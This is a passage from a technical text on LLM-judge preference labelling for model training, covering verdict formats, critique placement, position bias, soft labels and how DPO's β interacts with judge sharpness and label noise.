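In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this weighted reward to test how the form of the verdict affects training. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, sampling eight answers per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger gpt-oss-20b. It marked each criterion true or false in some runs and rated each from 0 to 10 in others. GPT-OSS-120B, the gold judge, then graded the trained policies on four test sets. Each cell in the table gives the score after training on true/false verdicts, then the score after training on ratings.

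| Policy | Judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.140, 0.139 | 0.266, 0.255 | 0.371, 0.400 | 0.302, 0.333 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | gpt-oss-20b | 0.158, 0.164 | 0.280, 0.285 | 0.383, 0.402 | 0.334, 0.349 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.260, 0.252 | 0.313, 0.315 | 0.558, 0.555 | 0.516, 0.505 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | gpt-oss-20b | 0.261, 0.269 | 0.321, 0.326 | 0.557, 0.589 | 0.522, 0.520 |

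Ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with gpt-oss-20b. Most of the gains were small, and several were within the variation between repeated runs.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the verdicts' accuracy, using the combined judgments of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the reference. More accurate verdicts did not reliably produce better policies. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true/false verdicts for both policies in both subjects, yet they usually trained the better policy. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but trained the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

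However, the two accuracy figures don't measure quite the same thing. A true/false verdict earns full credit if it matches the majority of the three reference models, while a rating loses credit for each point it differs from their average. If the reference models all rate a criterion 10 and the judge rates it 8, the judge gets 0.8, although it would have earned full credit by marking the criterion true. This difference in scoring may explain some of the apparent loss of accuracy.

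The researchers attribute the better policies to ratings producing fewer ties. Ratings reduced the share of groups with identical rewards, from which GRPO learns nothing, in seven of eight settings. Another of their results casts doubt on whether this fully accounts for the improvement. When gpt-oss-20b gave true/false verdicts without an explanation, 38.8% of the groups for Qwen3-1.7B in medicine had identical rewards, compared with 6.2% when it wrote an explanation first, but the two resulting policies scored almost the same on both medical test sets. Ratings were also more repeatable in seven of eight settings, which may have helped.

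Asking about every criterion in one call takes less compute than making a separate call for each, but it suits only the stronger judge. With Qwen2.5-3B, a single call made the judge more lenient, especially on criteria early in the list. In science, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 4.7% to 25.3% for one policy and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. With gpt-oss-20b, it rose by at most about three points. Separate calls produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons, but a rubric of ten criteria needs ten times as many of them, so a single call is probably the better choice with a capable judge.

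### Reasoning before or after the verdict

Asking a judge to reason before it answers often makes it somewhat more accurate. In Lee and colleagues' tests with the basic prompt, this raised agreement by 1.4 points on summaries, 1.3 on helpfulness and 1.2 on harmlessness. With the detailed prompt, it raised agreement by at most 0.6 points, and not at all on harmlessness.

Zhang and colleagues compared placing a critique before the true/false verdict, placing it after, and leaving it out, using the same policies, judges and test sets as before. Placing the critique after the verdict produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons. These were all eight comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B and four of the eight with gpt-oss-20b, where the differences were small.

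A language model writes from left to right, so a critique written after the verdict cannot change it. Asking for one can still affect the verdict because it changes the prompt, and this is the only systematic difference between "verdict, then critique" and "verdict only". For the weaker judge, it may matter more that a critique written first can be wrong and lead to a wrong verdict, as the researchers suggest. Critiques written afterwards were also more consistent with their verdicts in seven of eight settings. We would expect this if the judge were justifying a choice it had already made, so such a critique is weak evidence of why the judge chose as it did.

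A test with a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was inconclusive. Putting the critique after the verdict gave better results on three of four test sets, but by less than 0.01 each time, and worse results on the fourth, by 0.035. Reasoning first may still help in other settings, because the questions here came with detailed rubrics that already supplied part of the reasoning. A judge that must check a proof without a rubric has more to gain from working through it before giving a verdict, and judges trained to reason are a separate case.

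### Position bias

Many judges favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 0.80 probability of being better when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The average, 0.60, is a better label than either number. If the developer asked only once and kept only the winner, the order alone would decide the label.

The same two numbers give an estimate of the position bias. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)), which is 1.39 for 0.80 and −0.41 for 0.40. If coming first adds a fixed amount to A's log-odds and coming second subtracts the same amount, the judge's underlying preference for A is the midpoint, 0.49, and the position effect is 0.90, nearly twice as large. The midpoint converts back to a probability of 0.62, close to the 0.60 from averaging the probabilities directly, so the choice of averaging method makes little difference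 here.

In 2023, Lee and colleagues measured position bias by showing PaLM 2 judges each pair of summaries in both orders. The largest judge chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the mid-sized one on 21%, and the smallest on 56%. In these cases, the largest judge nearly always chose the first summary, while the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026, with their reasoning switched off. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in one position. On MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, this bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models usually had less bias. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.4 points, but GPT-5.4 had 8.3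 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 9.4.

A judge that errs toward the first answer as often as toward the second has no average position bias, even if many of its verdicts are unstable. It is better to count how often the verdict changes when the answers swap places. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which consists of harder questions with correct answers. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more stable on the harder questions.

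Published figures do not show which position a judge will favor on a new task, so a developer has to measure the bias with the actual prompt and data. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini favored the second position in 83% of its order-dependent verdicts on a set of summaries. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the same model preferred the answer shown first in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest position bias of 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but of its 908 order-dependent verdicts on the *BayesJudge* summaries, 794 favored the second position and one favored the first.

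Showing the judge every pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes a constant position bias but takes twice as many calls. Showing each pair once in random order takes no extra calls and turns the bias into random noise, which a larger dataset can partly average out. If swapping the order rarely changes the verdict, it may be better to use the same number of calls to judge twice as many prompts once each. The order should not depend on the source of the answers. If the stronger model's answer always comes first, a judge that favors first answers will seem to confirm that the stronger model is better.

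The developer may also be able to make the second call only for pairs whose verdict is likely to depend on the order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four judges. Using activations from one order, the classifiers predicted whether reversing the order would change the verdict, and they were more accurate than a baseline that did not use activations. The method requires access to the judge's internals, so it suits judges that the developer runs locally.

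### The judge's sampling temperature

The sampling temperature controls how randomly the judge picks each word. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one. Earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Temperature 0 is therefore the natural setting when the developer wants one verdict per pair.

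Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the largest position bias, so it made much the same mistakes every time.

A higher temperature is useful only if the developer samples several verdicts to see how uncertain the judge is, and even then the individual verdicts may get worse. When Lee and colleagues averaged over sampled rationales, each increase in temperature lowered the judge's agreement with people, and four samples did about as well as 16.

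### Three ways to get a soft label

A hard label records only the winner. For a soft label, the developer has three options.

Repeated sampling works with any judge. The developer asks the judge the same question several times at a temperature above 0 and counts the verdicts, so six out of ten for answer A gives an estimated preference of 0.60. But ten samples give a standard error of about 0.15, too large to distinguish 0.60 from 0.75. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes almost 100 calls per pair.

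Asking the judge for a stated score takes one call. The judge either writes down a probability or scores both answers, in which case the developer converts the difference between the scores into a probability with the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The result depends on how the difference is scaled. For scores of 8 and 6, using the difference of 2 directly gives a probability of 0.88, while dividing it by 5 first gives 0.60. The scores alone don't show which divisor is right, so the developer has to fit it to human labels.

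Recording the probabilities of the answer tokens gives the most detail per call, as in the example about bread. If "1" has a probability of 0.50 and "2" a probability of 0.33, with the remainder on other words, dividing the first by their sum gives 0.60. When most of the probability lies on other words, the judge has probably misunderstood the format, and the label is unreliable. Some commercial judges do not reveal token probabilities, and most providers in Norman and colleagues' study did not.

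The same method improves scores for single answers. Lee and colleagues read the probability of every score from 1 to 10 and took the expected score,

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If a judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the expected score is 7.1. Another answer might also have 7 as its most probable score but an expected score of 6.8. With whole-number scores, both answers would get a 7, and GRPO would give them the same advantage.

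### Why reasoning first makes the probabilities extreme

Token probabilities are much less useful when the judge reasons before it answers. The reasoning usually ends by naming the better answer, and the verdict repeats it, so the probability of each verdict token is close to 1 or 0 even if the judge could easily have reasoned its way to the other answer. To capture that uncertainty, the developer must sample several lines of reasoning and average the resulting probabilities. If six out of ten favor answer A, and each leads to a probability of 0.99 for its own choice, the average for A is about 0.60.

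Bai and colleagues met this problem in Constitutional AI. When the judge did not reason first, its probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer a 70% chance of being better, that answer was better about 70% of the time. Soft labels then worked much better than hard ones. When the judge did reason first, the labels were almost all near 0 or 1, and policies trained on them learned to give more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a range of 40% to 60%, which the main results use, helped more. Bai and colleagues describe these improvements as qualitative and give no figures.

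Clamping reduces the score difference that the reward model learns, but it does not restore the lost information. To fit a label of 0.99, the reward model must score the two answers 4.6 points apart, while a label of 0.60 requires a gap of only 0.41. When nearly every probability is 0.99 or 0.01, clamping turns them into 0.60s and 0.40s, which distinguish clear cases from close ones no better than hard labels do.

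### Rescaling the labels

A developer can also make soft labels sharper or flatter without calling the judge again. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature T gives

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

A label of 0.60 becomes about 0.69 at T = 0.5 and about 0.55 at T = 2. The winner stays the same at every T. This T acts on the finished label and is separate from the judge's sampling temperature.

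The developer should choose T using a few hundred pairs with human labels, picking the value at which the rescaled probabilities best predict those labels. If people agree with the judge on only 70% of the pairs it labels 0.90, the judge's labels are too sharp and T should be above 1. The right sharpness for training also depends on β.

The result depends on whether the developer averages the two orders before or after rescaling. In the earlier example, averaging 0.80 and 0.40 and then rescaling at T = 0.5 gives 0.69. Rescaling first gives 0.94 and 0.31, which average 0.62. Either procedure is defensible, but the developer has to fit T using the same one that produces the training labels.

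The raw output for each order is therefore worth storing, along with the exact prompt and the judge's version. The developer can later use the raw outputs to compute hard labels, averages or any rescaled version, but can't compute the averages or rescaled versions from a dataset that holds only the winners.

### Training on soft labels

A reward model can learn from soft labels by fitting its predicted probability to the judge's. For DPO, conservative DPO uses the label to weight the ordinary loss against the loss for the reversed pair. With a label of 0.60, training raises the policy's implied probability that answer 1 is better to 0.60 and pulls it back if it goes higher.

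Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, proposed an alternative. In the DPO loss, they replace the probability of the preferred answer with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities. The weights are p̂ for the preferred answer, where p̂ is its soft label, and 1 − p̂ for the other. For the rejected answer they swap the weights. After taking logarithms, most of this cancels, and the loss becomes

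$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(2\hat{p}-1)\,[\,h(y_1) - h(y_2)\,]\big)$$

where h is the log-ratio from the DPO loss and y₁ is the answer the judge prefers. The label only scales the margin. The factor 2p̂ − 1 is 0.9 for a label of 0.95, 0.2 for a label of 0.60, and 0 for a tie. Close pairs thus have little influence on the policy, but unlike in conservative DPO they never pull it back.

They tested the three losses on a small PaLM 2 policy. The labels came from the token probabilities of the largest PaLM 2, averaged over both orders of the two answers. The table shows how often the trained policy's answers beat the large model's answers. Plasma Plan is a set of everyday planning tasks, and its "uncertain" version leaves out pairs with labels of 0.80 or higher.

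| Dataset | DPO, hard labels | Conservative DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpfulness | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmlessness | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, uncertain | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Geometric averaging beat hard labels by two to three points on every dataset. Conservative DPO did worse than hard labels on four of the five datasets, and by 16 points on the uncertain one. Yet on average it was the best of the three methods at predicting which of two answers the judge would prefer. Evidently a model can match the judge's probabilities more closely without writing answers the judge likes more, and Furuta and colleagues attribute conservative DPO's poor results to this mismatch.

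The same judge labeled the data and evaluated the policies, so the gains do not show that people would prefer the answers. The original versions of the standard datasets also contained mostly labels between 0.95 and 1, for which the new loss is almost the same as ordinary DPO, so the researchers had to build pairs of answers closer in quality to get a wider spread of labels. A developer who trains only on the best and worst of several answers will have few close pairs and can expect less benefit from soft labels.

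The factor 2p̂ − 1 shrinks the margin, so the new loss also needed a different β. On Plasma Plan, the new loss worked best with β = 0.3, while ordinary DPO worked best with β = 0.1.

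## What β does, and why it depends on the judge

Every method built on the KL-penalized objective has a best β that depends on the labels in a similar way to Furuta and colleagues' loss, because of the objective's exact solution.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[\,r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

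Dividing the whole sum by β doesn't change which policy is best. The term r(y)/β can then move inside the logarithm as a factor, which gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}$$

The numerator would be a probability distribution over answers if it summed to 1. Rafailov and colleagues turn it into one by dividing by its total, Z:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

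The sum now equals log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*). Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the earlier example, the good answer has reward 1, the bad one has reward 0, and each has probability 0.5 under the reference model. The best policy gives the good answer 62% of the time at β = 2, 73% at β = 1, and 99.995% at β = 0.1. An answer that the reference model never gives has probability zero under the best policy too, however high its reward.

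This solution assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers, which a real network can't. Ji and colleagues show that the training method then affects which answers the policy favors. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on some of the best answers, while DPO tends to spread it across all the good ones and also gives too much to poor ones. In their test on movie reviews, the DPO policy gave too much probability to text that was unlikely under the reference model.

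### From the judge's probability to the policy's odds

DPO works from preferences instead of rewards, so the next step is to eliminate the reward. Solving the formula for π\* gives r(y) = β h(y) + β log Z, where h is the log-ratio from the DPO loss. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the rewards is the log-odds of the judge's preference. If the judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability p, then

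$$h(A) - h(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

or, without the logarithms,

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The DPO loss leads to the same result. The average loss on the pair is lowest when σ(β[h(A) − h(B)]) equals p, whether the developer trains on p as a soft label with conservative DPO or on many hard verdicts, a share p of which favor A.

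The table shows the factor by which the best policy multiplies A's odds against B.

| Judge's probability for A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 9 | 59,049 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the judge's odds. At β = 0.1, a common setting and the default of Rafailov and colleagues, it raises them to the tenth power, so odds of 3 to 1 become 59,049 to 1. Odds this large require only small changes per token, because the probability of a whole answer is a product over many tokens. If both answers are 200 tokens long, the policy can multiply the odds by 59,049 by making each token of A about 3% more likely and each token of B about 3% less likely.

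The policy may still favor B afterwards. If the reference model produces B a thousand times as often as A, a threefold change toward A leaves B far more likely, while a 59,049-fold change makes A about 59 times as likely as B. β therefore determines how large a gap between the reference model's probabilities the judge can reverse.

### A sharper judge acts like a smaller β

The judge's log-odds and β appear in the solution only as a ratio, so doubling the log-odds has the same effect as halving β. For example, probabilities of 0.75 and 0.90 correspond to log-odds of 1.10 and 2.20, so in the table, 0.90 at β = 1 gives the same factor as 0.75 at β = 0.5.

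Suppose a developer tunes β to 0.1 with a judge that typically gives the better answer a probability of 0.75, then switches to a judge that gives 0.90 on the same pairs. The policy's target log-ratio margin doubles, even though the two judges pick the same winners and so are equally accurate. The developer needs β = 0.2 to restore the old margin. This correction is exact only if the judges' log-odds differ by the same factor on every pair. A developer can estimate the factor by plotting one judge's log-odds against the other's on a few hundred pairs. Using the temperature T from the previous section to fit each judge's labels to human verdicts has much the same effect, because the target margin depends on T and β only through their product.

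The scale of a judge's scores matters in the same way for reinforcement learning. β must be ten times as large for scores from 0 to 10 as for the same scores divided by 10. Standard GRPO is an exception because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale.

Ji and colleagues tested how far the trade-off holds in practice. They split β into one coefficient that divides the reward and another that multiplies the policy's log-ratio, and proved that the optimum depends only on their product. They then trained four policies with EXO, their alternative to DPO, keeping the product at 0.05 while varying each coefficient by a factor of 20. GPT-4 chose the policies' answers over the dataset's preferred answers 57.5%, 59.5%, 60.0% and 52.0% of the time. Ji and colleagues conclude that the two coefficients have different effects during training. But GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts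 per policy, so each figure has a margin of error of almost ten points, and the results are also consistent with only the product mattering.

A small β amplifies the judge's mistakes along with its good judgments. If two answers are equally good but the judge prefers the longer one with probability 0.55, the best policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the longer answer's odds by more than 7. Raising β to 1 reduces this factor to 1.2, but it also weakens the effect of the judge's correct preferences.

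Sometimes no value of β is a good compromise. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs an example in which DPO either exploits errors in the estimated reward or stays too close to the reference model, whatever β is. Its method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty, which rises faster than the KL penalty when an answer's probability grows far beyond its value under the reference model. This works in the example, but *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) includes a test in which χPO failed to pick the best of three possible answers when the training pairs came from a different distribution than the reference model's. DPO also failed, while the paper's method, PEPO, found the best answer. Both cases are constructed, so they show that these failures can occur but not how often they do.

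### Random label errors

Suppose each verdict flips with probability ε, regardless of the pair. A preference of p then looks like

$$p_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With a flip rate of 10%, a preference of 0.90 becomes 0.82, and its odds fall from 9 to about 4.6. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds by about 4 million instead of 3.5 billion. For this pair, flipping has the same effect as raising β by 45%.

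A developer can't undo the flips by lowering β, however, because flips affect confident labels more than close ones. At a 10% flip rate, a preference of 0.60 becomes 0.58, which is equivalent to raising β by 26%, while 0.99 becomes 0.89, which is equivalent to more than doubling it. Even a judge that is certain appears to prefer A with odds of only 9 to 1. A developer who knows ε can do better by recovering p from the formula before training, but that doesn't work for errors that follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer responses.

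### Hard labels remove the limit

If p is 1, the odds p/(1 − p) are infinite, and raising them to the power 1/β leaves them infinite for every β. DPO then has no finite optimum because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so β no longer determines how far the policy should move. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues identified this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024, first released in 2023).

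This can happen even when the judge is uncertain. If it prefers A 80% of the time and the developer asks once, the recorded preference is either 1 or 0. Even if the developer collects three independent verdicts, all three will favor A about half the time. Most preference datasets contain one hard label per pair, so every pair in them looks certain.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three possible answers and one verdict on each pair: A beat B and C, and B beat C. They trained for 18,000 steps, ten times for each setting of the regularization coefficient. DPO always ended up giving A with near certainty, however strong the regularization was meant to be. They also warn that DPO can push an answer's probability to zero if the answer has never won a comparison. Nearly every rejected answer in a large dataset has never won, because it appears only once.

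Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), gives the margin a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

IPO's loss rises again if the margin goes past its target of 1/(2β). This target multiplies the preferred answer's odds by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1. If only a share p of the verdicts on a pair favor A, the target for A shrinks to (2p − 1)/(2β). IPO is therefore much less sensitive than DPO to a sharp judge. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 doubles DPO's target margin but raises IPO's by less than a quarter.

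IPO also has limits. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between two answers' probabilities, so both answers can lose probability to text outside the dataset while the margin stays on target. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, because the target is fixed, a policy can reach zero loss and still rank a pair incorrectly if the reference model favors the rejected answer by a log-ratio of more than 1/(2β). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems and left language models to later work.

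A simpler remedy is to replace the hard label 1 with 1 − ε. Ji and colleagues do this in EXO with ε = 0.001. This makes the optimum finite but hardly restrictive, because with their coefficient of 0.5 the target still multiplies the odds by about a million.

DPO policies trained on hard labels don't usually diverge. One reason is that a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, whereas the toy policies had a separate number for each answer. Suppose a judge prefers the shorter answer on 75% of several thousand similar prompts. No single pair has a finite optimum, but three pairs push the shared weights toward shorter answers for every one that pushes them toward longer answers, so the policy can settle roughly where the odds formula puts it for p = 0.75. This effect weakens if the policy memorizes individual pairs, for example during repeated passes over a small dataset.

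Another reason is that developers stop early, usually after one to three passes. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that early stopping limits the overfitting, and that training a separate reward model also helps. Reward models tend to underfit hard labels, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. With early stopping, however, the distance the model moves from the reference model depends partly on the learning rate and the number of steps, as well as on β.

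### Why a larger β can push harder at first

β's two roles seem to conflict. A larger penalty weight should keep the policy closer to the reference model, but a larger multiplier on the DPO margin looks like stronger pressure from the preferences. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses separate symbols for the two roles. In its version, γ scales the log-probabilities in the preference model and β weights an explicit KL penalty. DPO has only the first of these, and the paper warns that without an explicit penalty it can converge to a degenerate policy.

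Both readings are correct, but for different stages of training. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)\big], \qquad m = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The factor βσ(−βm) sets the size of the update. At the start of training, m is zero and the factor is β/2, so a larger β gives a larger update. As the margin m grows, the factor shrinks, and it shrinks sooner when β is large.

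| Margin m | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

At a margin of 5, a pair contributes equally to the gradient under both settings. Beyond that, the pair has little further effect on the model at β = 0.5 but continues to change it at β = 0.1. A long run therefore ends closer to the reference model with the larger β, as the objective implies. A short run with plain gradient descent can end further away with the larger β, because it stops before the gradients shrink.

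Most developers use adaptive optimizers such as Adam, or the RMSprop that Rafailov and colleagues used. These divide each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. A constant factor such as the initial β/2 therefore mostly cancels out, and the first steps are about equally large at every β. But β still changes how much weight pairs get relative to one another. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 10 gets about half the weight of a pair with a margin of zero. At β = 0.5, it gets about 1% as much, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy hasn't yet learned.

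A developer can check which stage a run has reached by comparing the average margin with its target. For soft labels around 0.75 at β = 0.1, the target is 11. If training stops at an average margin of 2, β has barely begun to limit the policy, and changing the learning rate or the number of steps will probably have more effect. Hard labels have no such target, but the table gives a rough guide to how much of the push remains.

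### Allowing for judge error in the loss

The methods described so far treat the recorded preference as correct. A developer can instead assume that the judge's probability is somewhat wrong and train the policy for the worst case.

DPO-PRO, which Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, introduced, requires a soft label q for each pair. It assumes that the prompts and answers are reliable and that the true preference p satisfies

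$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho$$

where the developer chooses ρ. During training, the loss uses whichever permitted p is worst for the current policy. If the policy already favors A, that is q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or zero if the result is negative. With ρ = 0.1, a label of 0.75 becomes 0.61, and at β = 0.1 the policy's target falls from a 59,049-fold change in the odds to about a 100-fold one. For labels between about 0.35 and 0.65, the permitted range includes 0.5, and the policy does best not to move at all.

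DPO-PRO's allowance for error shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1 and disappears for hard labels. The method therefore gives little protection against a judge that is confidently wrong, including one whose probabilities are extreme because it reasoned before judging.

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small model, on UltraFeedback prompts. They used soft labels from a reward model and added random flips at different rates. GPT-4o mini then compared the policies' answers with the dataset's preferred ones. The table shows how often it chose the policy's answer.

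| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO was better only at the 60% flip rate, where most labels are wrong, so any method that learns less from them has an advantage. At 30%, already a high rate for a judge, ordinary DPO was better.

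The results were more favorable on a task from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that runs a maternal health phone program. The policy writes scoring rules that decide which mothers receive a limited number of calls from health workers. GPT-4o mini judged each pair of rules ten times to supply the soft labels. DPO-PRO beat DPO by 1% to 6% without added flips and by 1% to 3% with 30% flips when measured by human-designed scoring rules, though comparisons by a model judge were mixed. Ordinary DPO also improved on the human-designed measure when the researchers added flips. They suggest that the noise kept the policy from fitting accidental patterns, which is plausible because flips act much like a larger β.

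Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, consider online training, in which the policy writes the answers that the judge compares. They assume that the judge's probability is off by at most ρ on every possible pair. The worst case then adds a simple penalty to the loss:

$$\rho\,\beta\;\mathbb{E}\,\big|h(y_1) - h(y_2)\big|$$

The expectation is over pairs of answers from the current policy. DPO-PRO's adjustment has nearly the same form, with √(ρq(1 − q)) in place of ρ. The main difference is that Li and colleagues make the same allowance for confident and uncertain labels. In the earlier example, the judge gave the longer of two equally good answers a probability of 0.55, and an allowance of 0.05 would cancel that bias for a single pair. Li and colleagues' theory also requires every probability to stay more than ρ away from 0 and 1, which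 rules out hard labels.

Their experiment used 12 candidate answers per prompt and a policy with only seven parameters, and the judge's probabilities were off by up to 0.075. Averaged over ten runs, the penalty reduced the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932. But a policy identical to the reference model has a loss of log 2, or 0.6931, whatever the judge prefers. The average margin between two answers was only 0.0025, compared with 0.49 without the penalty, so the robust policy had learned almost nothing. If ρ is too large, the policy minimizes its worst-case loss by ignoring the judge and staying close to the reference model. A developer who tries either method should therefore estimate ρ from the judge's measured errors on human-labeled pairs, and check that the policy still improves on the reference model.

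## Setting β in DPO

The odds formula relates β to the judge's sharpness, but it doesn't give developers a starting value. Many keep the default of 0.1. Researchers who have tried several values report best results at settings from 0.01 to 0.2, and differences between their experiments explain much of that spread.

### What the sweeps found

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral-7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. On 256 test prompts, GPT-4 chose the policy's answer over the dataset's preferred answer 72.26% of the time at β = 0.1, 64.85% at 0.5 and 58.59% at 0.8. Each figure has a margin of error of five to six points, so the drop from 0.1 to 0.8 is larger than chance would explain. The best value may be below 0.1, a range they did not test.

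In *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, Dong (2025) tested lower values of β. At β = 0.001, a model of 0.5 billion parameters won 18.6% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries. It won 22.5% at 0.01, 21.8% at 0.02, 19.7% at 0.05 and 17.9% at 0.1. But Dong's method, Selective-DPO, computes the loss on only 40% of the tokens and uses a separate model of 10 billion parameters as the reference. Both changes affect the log-ratios that β multiplies, so a β of 0.01 here may not correspond to 0.01 in ordinary DPO.

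On narrow tasks, β has sometimes made almost no difference. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, with the correct label as the preferred answer. Accuracy was 89.72% at β = 0.1, 89.75% at 0.2 and 89.69% at 0.5, a spread of about 24 of the 40,430 test items. They ran each setting once. Their loss leaves out the reference model, so β could not keep the policy close to one.

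*Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) tuned a Mistral model on nursing notes and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 14.20 at β = 0.01, 13.98 at 0.05 and 14.12 at 0.1, and these differences are much smaller than the spread of almost 3 around each figure. β mattered more in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which trained Ministral-8B on 2,540 legal pairs. A β of 0.1 worked best, and at 0.01 the model lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

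The largest sweep varied β and the learning rate together. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models on Olmo 3's preference data and, in separate runs, on UltraFeedback. They averaged standardized scores from eleven benchmarks, four of which use a model to judge chat answers. The nine settings tried on both datasets combined a β of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04 with a learning rate of 1, 2 or 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the table shows the best of them. The last column shows how the best setting for Olmo 3's data did on UltraFeedback, from 0 (best of the nine) to 1 (worst).

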